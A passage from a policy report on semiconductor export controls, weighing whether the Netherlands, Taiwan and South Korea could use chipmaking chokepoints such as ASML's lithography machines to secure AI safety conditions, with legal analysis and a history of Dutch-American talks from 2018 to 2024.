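The European Court of Justice dealt with the same overlap in 1995, in a case about a German company, Werner, that wanted to ship an industrial furnace to Libya. The court held that export restrictions belong to EU trade policy even when their purpose is security. It also held that EU law allowed Germany to restrict the sale on grounds of public security, which includes external security. A serious disturbance to foreign relations could be enough to justify a restriction.

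### Grounds for refusal

Article 15 requires governments to take into account "all relevant considerations", including international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that the buyer passes the item on. The article's word "including" leaves the list open. A government can also suspend or revoke a licence it has granted, and the Dutch order expressly allows this for reasons of foreign and security policy.

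In explaining the 2023 order, the ministry concentrates on advanced weapons but adds that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies. It also cites the country's exceptional position in the chip supply chain as a reason the measure is proportionate. When the Government of the Netherlands extended the controls, its announcement, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), stressed that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was not an export ban.

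### Spare parts and servicing

Because installed machines need maintenance, control over parts may matter as much as control over new machines. The Dutch list includes specially designed parts and accessories for the NXT:1980i, as well as software for its use. ASML can request one licence for the machine and its parts, but listed parts it sends later also need a licence. Since April 2025 the list has also covered equipment that raises a listed machine's output by at least 1 per cent, under the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025).

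Visits by engineers are harder to stop. EU law requires a licence for technical assistance on listed items mainly when it could contribute to the weapons and military uses in Article 4. Even then, it exempts the minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that received an export licence. It does not specify whether this exemption still applies if the government later revokes the licence. A Dutch government that wanted to disable machines abroad would have a clearer legal basis for withholding parts than for recalling engineers.

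### How the destination changes the answer

An exporter may not need an individual licence to sell to a customer in a friendly country, because the EU has a general authorisation that any exporter can use if it meets the conditions. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the destinations include the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taiwan and South Korea are not included. The authorisation excludes some sensitive items, and the table is based on the assumption that it covers lithography machines.

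| Machine | Control list | Sale to the United States | Sale to Taiwan or South Korea | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | EU | General authorisation | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| DUV immersion, overlay up to 1.50 nm | EU | General authorisation | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| DUV immersion, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |

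On this reading, the Dutch government has more control over an old machine going to Intel than over a new one. The government could forbid ASML to use the general authorisation, but only if it reasonably suspected that the company could not comply with the rules. The Commission could also remove the United States from the list of destinations, as it did with Russia in 2022, but the Netherlands cannot do this alone.

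The Dutch government has much stronger control over sales to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, but this could also change. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the quantum industry group QuIC has asked the EU to extend the general authorisation to South Korea. If the Commission did so for lithography as well, the Dutch government would no longer decide on each sale of EUV machines to Korean memory makers.

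### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit for exports of strategic high-tech commodities. The Ministry of Economic Affairs administers the list of these goods, which largely follows the EU's. Taiwan's diplomatic status keeps it out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it adopts international controls voluntarily. The ministry also keeps a list of foreign organisations, and Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them with controlled goods. Separate laws protect the most advanced chipmaking processes and require approval for large investments abroad, which gives the government some control over what TSMC builds in Arizona.

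South Korea also separates goods from know-how. Under its Foreign Trade Act, companies need a permit to export items on a strategic list, which the trade ministry can amend by public notice. A second law protects "national core technologies", including advanced methods for making memory chips. A company that developed such a technology with state funding needs approval to transfer it abroad. A company that funded the research itself must notify the government, which can block the transfer on security grounds.

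SK hynix and Samsung can therefore face the same government veto, but only over a product or technology that the law covers. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea shares trade powers with a body like the EU, so each can change its own list faster than the Netherlands can change Annex I. Both systems are still meant to protect security, and neither includes AI safety as a ground for refusal.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

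The US Export Administration Regulations cover goods in the United States and American goods anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign goods through the de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). If a machine falls under either rule, the US Department of Commerce can require a licence even when ASML ships it from the Netherlands to China.

Whether the de minimis rule applies depends on the American parts inside a product. Officials count only parts that would themselves need an American licence for the destination, and compare their value with the price of the whole product. For most countries, including China, the usual threshold is 25 per cent. If a $60 million machine contains $9 million of controlled American parts, the share is 15 per cent and the rule does not apply.

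When the threshold is zero, a single controlled American part of any value gives the United States jurisdiction over an export. The United States set this threshold in October 2023 for immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. The threshold did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch extended their controls to the same range in September 2024, and Dylan notes that this ended American jurisdiction over those exports.

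The FDPR can apply to a machine with no American parts if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or produced the machine in a plant that depends on American equipment. Each version of the rule also specifies destinations or buyers. In December 2024 the United States introduced two versions for chipmaking equipment, one aimed at countries including China and the other at named companies. Both versions also apply to machines containing a chip made with American technology. Almost every modern chip is made with American technology, so almost every modern chipmaking machine contains one.

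The Commerce Department exempted exports from countries whose controls it considered equivalent, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. ASML's exports from the Netherlands were therefore exempt from the new requirement, but Dylan points out that the rules still covered its machines when someone re-exported them from third countries.

An ally's exemption is less secure under the 2024 rules than it was under the de minimis rule of 2023. In 2023, an ally qualified by adding the machine to its own control list. Under the 2024 rules, the Commerce Department chooses the exempt countries and can remove one. In both cases the ally makes the final decision on each licence, but it has to adopt a control that Washington designed. The Dutch government's authority over licences therefore doesn't show how much it gained in those negotiations.

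Although American law can forbid a sale to China, it cannot require the Dutch minister to approve a sale to Taiwan, so a Dutch refusal would stand legally. The United States could respond by withholding the light source that ASML needs, since it comes from San Diego and is an ordinary American export.

### Refusing a friendly country for AI safety reasons

Suppose the Dutch government agreed to license ASML's exports of EUV machines to TSMC only if TSMC stopped making processors for developers that refused outside safety testing. Because EUV machines are on the EU list, the government could require a licence without proving a threat to public security, but it would have to defend the condition under Article 15.

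The open wording of that article helps the government. Frontier models that could assist with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks raise recognisable security concerns, and Article 15 allows the government to consider both foreign policy and the intended use of the goods. But the machine is several steps removed from those dangers. TSMC uses it to print wafers, another company designs the processors, a cloud company installs them and a developer trains the model. ASML could argue that the government was using the export licence to regulate companies that were not party to the sale.

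Dutch administrative law also forbids an authority from using a power for any purpose other than the one for which it was granted. In the explanation of its 2023 order, the ministry expects licence conditions mainly to ensure that goods arrive and that the buyer uses them as declared. A condition on what TSMC's customers do would go much further. A ban on supplying processors to a laboratory that was developing weapons would be easier to defend than a general demand for safety testing, because its link to security would be direct. No court has decided either question.

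The public security ground in Article 9 applies only to unlisted items, so it could support a new control on older machines or related services, but not a second control on EUV. The Werner judgment suggests that courts would give the government some room in defining a security threat. Courts would still ask whether the measure was proportionate and whether a less restrictive one would work. The human rights ground could fit exports that enable mass surveillance or repression, but it would be a weak basis for blocking exports to an American company that had merely released a model without enough testing.

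A separate 2015 EU regulation on exports may offer another legal route, though it is as untested as the others. It lets member states restrict exports on grounds that include public security and the protection of human life and health. The dual-use regulation expressly preserves this right in its articles on unlisted items. It is unclear whether a member state could use this right to stop the export of an EUV machine that the general authorisation already allows.

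### World trade law

The Netherlands would also have to justify a refusal under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article XI prohibits most export bans and restrictions other than taxes. If the Dutch government withheld machines from TSMC, Taiwan, a full member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), could bring a complaint there. The EU would probably have to defend the case.

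Article XXI permits a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception covers only certain cases, such as trade in goods that supply a military establishment, or action taken in a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government may judge for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in a 2019 ruling on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian trade. It accepted Russia's defence but held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, meaning a situation such as armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

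Restrictions on chip exports to China fit the exception better than restrictions on machines for Taiwan would. The Netherlands has no conflict with Taiwan, and a danger from frontier AI models is not obviously an emergency in relations between states. A government might do better to argue that TSMC's chips would supply a military establishment, but that argument would cover only some of the company's production.

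Article XX offers another defence, for measures necessary to protect human life or health. It suits AI safety better because it doesn't require an international emergency. The government would have to show that the restriction made a real contribution to safety and did not discriminate arbitrarily between countries. Blocking machine exports to Taiwan while allowing them to similar developers elsewhere might count as arbitrary discrimination. China defended its restrictions on rare earth exports partly on environmental grounds, and lost in 2014. No panel has considered whether an AI safety condition would qualify.

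Even a defeat at the WTO might not force the government to change its policy quickly. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing party can often block a ruling by appealing. Taiwan could still retaliate, and a violation would weaken the EU's own complaints about other countries' export restrictions.

The EU could remove some of the uncertainty by adding AI safety to the dual-use regulation as a ground for controlling exports. It made a comparable change in 2021, when it added a control on unlisted surveillance technology that could contribute to repression. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the regulation to identify its shortcomings. The Netherlands could suggest the AI safety ground during the evaluation, but the Commission would have to formally propose the change,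 and the European Parliament and a large majority of member states would have to agree to it.

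## The Dutch-American talks on lithography exports, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024 the United States repeatedly pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling lithography machines to China. Few firms have a monopoly as strong as ASML's, so if the Dutch government had little leverage in these talks, states with weaker chokepoints probably have even less. Dylan chose the case for this reason, and doubts that ASML gives the Dutch much leverage. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), by contrast, write that the company gives Europe "great leverage" in chip supply chains.

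### The EUV licence that expired

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the American response, relying mostly on unnamed sources. The US Department of Commerce audited the machine, and one source said its American content was below the 25 per cent threshold in the de minimis rule. The United States therefore could not block the sale directly.

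American officials turned to persuasion instead and held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave the Dutch an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

The licence expired unused on 30 June, and the government did not renew it. Grimberg writes that the Dutch revoked the licence, but Reuters reported that it expired, citing the date in the foreign ministry's public database. ASML applied again. The government neither approved nor explicitly prohibited the sale, and this kept the machine out of China.

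Dutch officials had security concerns of their own. *Small state influence in high stakes games* (van Veen, 2024), a master's thesis at Leiden University, describes an October 2020 analysis in which the Dutch defence ministry advised against exporting EUV machines. The ministry warned that two machines would help China make more advanced chips and build an independent chip industry, with uses in missile navigation and autonomous systems. But it wrote this more than a year after the licence expired. It also mentioned urgent American appeals and called the United States the Netherlands' most important strategic security partner. The analysis is therefore weak evidence that the Dutch would have stopped the sale without American pressure.

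### An unpublished deal

The United States next turned to DUV machines. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had taken these off their control list in 2014 because EUV was replacing DUV as the most advanced technology. When the United States tried to put them back on the list, the Dutch government at first refused, with support from Germany and Belgium. According to Grimberg, the Dutch government felt it had conceded enough by restricting EUV.

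On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American equipment for making advanced chips. It then asked its allies to adopt similar controls, since Dutch and Japanese companies could otherwise sell China what American companies no longer could. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, responded that the United States could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too".

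President Biden raised the matter with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan reached a deal with the Dutch to limit exports of DUV immersion machines. Japan also joined, but the governments did not publish the terms. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that some Dutch commitments might never become public. For example, the government could refuse certain licences by default without changing any published rule. This makes it hard to tell whether the Dutch later carried out the deal faithfully.

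In a March 2023 letter, Minister Schreinemacher told parliament that new controls were coming to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons of mass destruction, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The government issued the order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), the order covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines.

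The Dutch government called the measure "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), but the trade press expected the government to refuse licences for Chinese customers. Van Gerven wrote in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that the United States reportedly still wanted more restrictions.

### ASML's sales to China

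The government then gave ASML licences to keep shipping the newly controlled machines to China until the end of 2023. TMTPost's *ASML* (2023) reported that the company expected to receive almost no such licences after that. Dylan cites reports that ASML shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November.

On 17 October 2023, during this rush, the United States announced that it was extending its own controls to less precise machines such as the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The zero de minimis threshold removed the obstacle the United States had met in the EUV case. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what the extension meant for Dutch sovereignty.

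American officials were also unhappy about the shipments the Dutch had licensed. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised them with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November. A former US official told Dylan that Wennink shifted the blame to the Dutch government, which had been surprised by how many machines ASML was selling. Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink that month.

The government then revoked part of a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, machines that cost €80 million to €90 million each. Dylan dates this to January 2024, but ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on 1 January, says that the revocation had already happened and that the licence was for shipments in 2023. The change affected a small number of Chinese customers. According to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), Bloomberg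 attributed the decision to American pressure. Because ASML expected no licences for 2024, it probably lost only the last few weeks of permitted sales.

China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. Its share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26 to 45 per cent over the same period and reached 70 per cent in 2024. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* puts ASML's total sales to China in 2024 at nearly $12 billion.

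Sales could rise despite the controls because Chinese companies could still buy the older immersion machines for factories that did not make advanced chips. The figures do not show what the controls cost ASML, because some customers may have bought early for fear of further restrictions, and ASML might have sold even more without the controls. But the company said after each new round of rules that it expected no material effect on its finances.

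### Dutch licences on American terms

In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing sensitive equipment in China that it had sold before the Dutch controls, Fortune (2024) reported. Grimberg writes that without servicing, some Chinese factories might have had to close within weeks or months. Press reports in July suggested that the United States might extend its jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) if its allies did not add restrictions. Two weeks later, van Gerven (2024) relayed a Reuters report that the Netherlands would be exempt from the coming American rule.

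On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i by extending its export controls. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) notes that the Dutch order adopted American wording in its passages on lithography, and that the United States had updated its rules the day before.

| In force from | Government | ASML machines | Overlay |
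|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i, NXT:2100i | 1.50 nm or less |
| November 2023 | United States | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i, for making advanced chips | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i, for any use | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |

The Dutch order requires a licence for more sales than the American rule did, because it applies regardless of what the buyer intends to make. The Dutch government kept the decision on servicing for itself and did not order a general stop to it.

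The United States exempted the Netherlands from its December 2024 export rules only because it expected the exempt countries to follow with rules of their own, according to Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*. A month later, in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025), Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" but that the two countries were "aligned" on China.

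### What former officials remember

Dylan's study adds the recollections of senior officials who took part. The author gives only a first name, but the biography matches that of Dylan Rogers in the Kennedy Trust's *Introducing our Kennedy Scholars for 2025-26*. Rogers worked on international AI governance at the UK AI Security Institute before going to Harvard. The study took a few weeks and previews a longer paper, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

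Dylan categorized the answers to three questions: whether the Dutch would have restricted DUV machines on the same timeline without American pressure, what gave them leverage, and why the United States did not use the FDPR earlier. For the last question, Dylan recorded a reason if it came up at least once in a transcript, so a passing remark counts as much as a long explanation.

The interviews supported the view that American pressure determined the timing. One former US official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Both sides mentioned control over ASML as a source of Dutch leverage. Interviewees also mentioned a small team of Dutch officials with strong technical knowledge, the government's close cooperation with ASML, and the personal attention of Rutte and the Dutch national security adviser, Geoffrey van Leeuwen.

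Former US officials gave the value of the alliance as their main reason for holding back the FDPR. Some also worried that allied companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

The study is better evidence of how some American officials thought than of how common their views were. Dylan does not state in the text how many people took part, or mention a second person checking the categories. The officials were also looking back, and several now think they should have pushed harder or sooner. That regret may lead them to remember their restraint as more of a free choice than it was. American officials also have some reason to present restraint as generosity, as Dutch officials do to present compliance as their own decision.

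Their silence about retaliation would be stronger evidence if Dylan had asked each of them about it directly, which is unclear. But it fits with what interviewees said elsewhere, including one who found the idea of the Dutch retaliating against the United States "sort of hard to imagine".

### The case that the Dutch had leverage

The United States restricted its own companies before it asked the Dutch to restrict ASML, and American officials described this as a concession. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls, said in October 2022 that allies kept asking the United States to have "skin in the game", and called the new controls a "down payment". A former official told Dylan that the controls were a "bet" that the Dutch would agree fairly quickly. The controls hurt Lam Research more than any other American equipment maker.

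The talks also dealt with an old Dutch complaint. Chinese chipmakers were using American deposition and etching machines to make up for their lack of EUV machines, and the Dutch saw ASML giving up sales while American companies profited from the workaround.

The United States had good reason to make concessions, since its policy would not work without ASML. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* makes this argument. Companies that commented on the American rules made it too, warning that equipment from other countries could undercut controls the United States imposed alone.

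The Dutch also gained time. About seven months passed between the January deal and the start of the Dutch controls, and the licences then allowed shipments for another four months. ASML delivered many machines to China in those months, which it could not have done if the Dutch had stopped exports at once. Van Veen notes that Tom Long counts foot-dragging and partial implementation among the ways a small state can influence a great power.

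The United States asked the Dutch to stop servicing lithography machines, but the Dutch kept their case-by-case policy. This may be a better sign of leverage than the delay, because the difference between the request and the result is public. But nobody outside the two governments knows how many service requests the Dutch have refused.

Dylan also considers whether the American extension of October 2023 helped the Dutch by letting them tell China that they had no choice. This argument is weak without evidence that the Dutch government wanted the extension, because any defeat could otherwise count as a hidden success. The questions in parliament suggest that the extension was unwelcome.

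### The case that they did not

Dylan doubts that the October 2022 controls were a concession, because the United States would not have imposed them without expecting them to hurt Chinese chip production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) defends them only on grounds of national security and human rights. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, argued that the matter was too urgent to wait for other countries to agree. An official justification would probably not mention a bargain with an ally, so the omission does not rule out Dutch influence. The need for Dutch support may have affected the timing of the controls or their severity for American companies. Still, no public evidence shows that the United States would have left its companies unrestricted if ASML had not existed.

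The delay is also doubtful evidence of Dutch resistance. According to Dylan, the two governments had fully agreed the timetable by January 2023, so what looked like resistance was a coordinated process. But the Dutch could have demanded a slow timetable. Without the text of the deal or a record of the opening positions, it is impossible to say who wanted the extra months.

The shipments of late 2023 seem to have exceeded what American officials expected. One of them recalled that the Dutch commitment was "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". If the Dutch government was stretching the deal on purpose, it gave way soon after the Americans objected. But if the sales surprised it as much as Dylan reports, ASML had found room to sell more without the government planning it, and the company's gain would be weak evidence about the Dutch state's leverage.

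The United States could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) from the beginning, and a former official described it as a "pistol on the table". Grimberg thinks this threat drove Dutch decisions, even though the article's main lesson is that sovereign states can decide for themselves. The Dutch government did make the decisions, but American pressure had narrowed its choices.

There is no sign that the Dutch ever threatened to withhold EUV machines from American companies or their suppliers. Dylan thinks that carrying out such a threat would have been "mutually assured destruction at best". The Dutch also had little reason to try, because ASML could absorb the controls and its sales to China were growing. In terms of the earlier bargaining model, the concession was worth too little to justify the risk. The talks therefore don't show what the Dutch would do if they had more at stake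 than DUV sales.

### Shared aims and American restraint

The Dutch may have accepted the policy partly because they agreed with it. Rutte argued in early 2023 that technological leadership should stay in the West, and said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made American military strength even more important. If the two governments wanted the same thing, the result is less useful for judging which of them was stronger.

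Agreement is probably a better explanation of why the Dutch accepted controls than of when they did. Dutch policy towards China had been hardening, but Dylan finds that it focused on reducing dependence on Chinese imports rather than on restricting exports. Even if every interviewee thought that American pressure decided the timing, the Dutch might have introduced similar controls later without it. In that case, the controls would be neither purely coerced nor an independent Dutch choice.

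The United States may also have held back for reasons unrelated to Dutch power. The Biden administration had promised to rebuild alliances, and Sullivan has said of allies that "you work with them rather than coerce them". If that belief held the United States back, the Dutch would lose this protection under a president who cared less about allies. The first Trump administration is a poor comparison because, although it also relied on persuasion, it had found no direct legal way to stop the EUV sale, and by late 2019 it was considering a lower de minimis threshold.

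The alliance is hard to separate completely from the chokepoint. The United States valued the Netherlands partly for what it could contribute, and much of that was control over ASML. An official who spoke of preserving voluntary cooperation may have been thinking that the policy needed Dutch customs officers and ASML's engineers to carry it out. Dylan categorizes the alliance and the fear of retaliation as separate reasons, but a wish not to lose Dutch cooperation could belong to either.

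The worry that foreign firms would design out American parts also restrained the United States. Many companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that its controls encouraged foreign firms to avoid American products. This incentive grows the more often the United States uses its claim over American parts. The Dutch government benefits from that without having to threaten anything, although ASML could hardly replace its American light source soon. The restraint has limits, though, and in April 2026 a senior Republican in Congress was again asking the US government to curb ASML's DUV sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

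### A dispute about China, not AI safety

AI came up in these talks as a military technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that it would improve China's military planning and decision-making, and the Dutch defence ministry had similar concerns about autonomous systems. In the published accounts, neither side asked for outside testing of frontier models or for better protection against their theft. The talks made it harder for Chinese developers to obtain compute, but that was an American aim from the start.

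The Dutch would also be in a different position if they wanted an AI safety rule. In the dispute over China, the United States needed them to change their policy, and they could protect ASML's sales by doing nothing. To get a safety rule, they would have to persuade the United States to do something new. If they used ASML for this, they would be threatening the supply of machines to American companies or to TSMC, which makes chips for those companies. The talks show only how the United States treated an ally that was slow to help, not how it would treat one that threatened American access to chips.

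The Dutch would probably find it harder to win a safety rule than to delay a restriction on exports to China. But American policy on China was unusually consistent, and both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration pressed the Dutch over ASML. If a safety rule divided American policymakers, the Dutch might find allies in Washington that they lacked in these talks.

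## What Taiwan and South Korea have gained and conceded

In the talks over ASML, the Dutch risked at worst losing control over some sales to China. Taiwan and South Korea have faced American tariffs on their main exports, and both depend on the United States for their defence. But their bargaining position is stronger than the Dutch one in one respect, because American companies would feel a halt in deliveries of chips much sooner than one in lithography machines.

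### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from a Chinese attack. In one version, China might hold back because a war would cut off chips its own industries need, while in the other, the United States might defend Taiwan because it cannot do without TSMC. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the second version as an effort to make Taiwanese chips so indispensable that Washington has to defend the island militarily.

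The Chinese version assumes that Beijing would weigh unification against economic losses, which it might not do. American export controls have also weakened this version by keeping the most advanced AI processors from most Chinese buyers. China would therefore lose fewer of these processors in a war than it would have before 2022, though it still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan.

Fighting for the factories might not save them, which weakens the American version of the argument. The factories need steady electricity, imported chemicals and regular servicing by foreign engineers, so a blockade could halt production even if no missile hit them. A US government that cared only about the chips might prefer to press Taiwan into an accommodation with China, or to build factories at home.

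Goldstein objects for a different reason, arguing that the interests at stake aren't worth a war with a nuclear-armed China. That is a view about what the United States should do, and the shield could still work if American leaders disagreed. Goldstein also fears that TSMC's factories in Arizona will draw the United States into a conflict by giving it a larger economic interest in Taiwan. People in Taiwan usually worry about the opposite, that the factories will end American dependence and remove the shield. Which worry is right depends on whether the Arizona factories could operate without Taiwan. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan, so for now a war would hurt American production too.

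The absence of an attack doesn't confirm the silicon shield theory, since China may have held back for military reasons. Even if the shield works, it doesn't give Taiwan leverage over any particular decision, because Taiwan asks for nothing in return for its chips. The shield may even make it harder for Taiwan to threaten to withhold chips, since cutting off American customers to win a dispute would damage one of their reasons for defending it. Taiwan's export decisions and trade talks are easier to judge.

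### Huawei and SMIC

On 10 June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list. They were among 601 organisations added from China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that the aim was to limit the two companies' ability to develop advanced AI chips.

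The United States had not publicly demanded the listing, but it had reason to be unhappy with Taiwan. In late 2024 analysts found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, and in April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might be fined more than $1 billion. Taiwan gave up little by making the listing, because American rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. The listing probably affected smaller Taiwanese suppliers of materials and equipment more.

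The listing was a modest exercise of power. Taiwan acted years after the United States had blacklisted both companies, and WorldECR notes that Taiwan's updates mainly follow the lists of the United Nations and friendly countries.

### Chip curbs on South Africa

Taiwan's clearest attempt to use chips as a threat was against South Africa, which cut formal relations decades ago but let Taiwan keep a representative office in Pretoria. In April 2024 South Africa told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, away from the seat of government. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that companies would need approval to export most chips to South Africa. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called this the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China.

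*Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that Taiwan's curbs on exports to South Africa covered 47 products. Taiwan suspended them two days after announcing them, and its foreign ministry said that South Africa had asked for negotiations about the office. BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) interprets the suspension as a sign that Taiwan was uncomfortable with using chips in diplomatic disputes.

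Taiwan won only talks, and South Africa had not agreed to leave the office where it was. This could still count as a small success, because Taiwan got the talks before it had to carry out its threat. But the threat was weaker than Taiwan's market share suggests. South African companies could have bought many of the chips through distributors in other countries, and South Africa's foreign ministry pointed out that the country supplies palladium and related metals to the chip industry.

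Taiwan would have lost few sales by going ahead with the export curbs. The larger risk was that customers elsewhere would begin to doubt its reliability as a supplier. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung nevertheless said in November 2025 that such curbs were still among the measures "under assessment", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

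Taiwan gave up the tool within two days when it used it against South Africa, which does not protect Taiwan or buy much of what it makes. Taiwan therefore seems very unlikely to threaten the United States with it.

### Keeping the newest processes at home

In late 2025 officials described Taiwan's limit on the processes TSMC can take abroad as "N-2", meaning that a foreign factory must be at least two generations behind the most advanced one in Taiwan. How strict this is depends on what officials count as a generation. TSMC plans to start mass production of its A14 process in 2028, and another process, A16, comes between A14 and the 2-nanometre process. If A16 counts as a generation, TSMC could make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona once A14 production begins in Taiwan, but it would have to wait longer if A16 is only a variant of the 2-nanometre process.

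This rule is under pressure from American demands for more advanced production in the United States. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment, bringing the total to $265 billion. The cabinet responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). It also said it respected companies' decisions to expand in the United States (Chuang, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*, 2026).

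So far Taiwan has kept its lead while giving up little, but the rule has not been seriously tested, because TSMC has its own reasons to start each new process near its research centres, where its engineers can fix early problems. The rule would be tested if the company wanted to start a new process in Arizona and the government had to refuse.

### The request to split production

In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had proposed a "50-50" split, in which half of the chips Americans use would be made in the United States. He reversed the silicon shield argument, saying the United States could protect Taiwan better if it did not have to rely on the island for nearly all its advanced chips. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's negotiators, replied that they had made no such commitment and would not agree to one.

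Lutnick made a similar demand in January 2026, saying that Washington wanted 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States. Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin said this would not happen. His ministry expected about 80 per cent of chips made with 5-nanometre or more advanced processes to come from Taiwan in 2036, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). In February, Cheng called the 40 per cent goal "impossible".

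Seven months later, Lutnick was still saying that the two countries' trade deal called for Taiwan to move 40 per cent of its chip production, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). The official American summary of the deal does not include that figure.

Taiwan therefore refused a numerical target that it thought it could not meet, and seems to have kept it out of the deal. But TSMC's planned American investment rose from $165 billion to $265 billion, which gives the United States part of what it asked for.

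### The trade and investment deal

Taiwanese goods faced an American tariff of 20 per cent when Taiwan and the United States reached their deal on 15 January 2026. The United States was also preparing tariffs on chips under Section 232 of its Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The deal cut the general rate to 15 per cent and promised Taiwan favourable treatment under any chip tariff. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would support them with another $250 billion in credit guarantees.

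Taiwanese companies that build chip factories in the United States can import some chips without paying the Section 232 tariff. The limit is 2.5 times a factory's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its capacity once it is complete.

| Stage | Duty-free imports | Made in the United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Completed | 150 | 100 | 250 |

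The total is the same at both stages, so the company can replace imports with local production as the factory opens. But to serve all its American customers without paying the full tariff, it would eventually have to make in the United States 40 per cent of what it sells them. Lutnick demanded the same percentage, but of a much larger amount, since TSMC also sells to the rest of the world. Companies can also import above the limit at a reduced rate.

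The two sides signed a fuller agreement in February. The US trade representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* lists what Taiwan conceded. Taiwan would remove or reduce 99 per cent of its tariff barriers and accept American cars built to American safety standards. It also planned to buy $84.8 billion worth of American energy, aircraft and power equipment by 2029.

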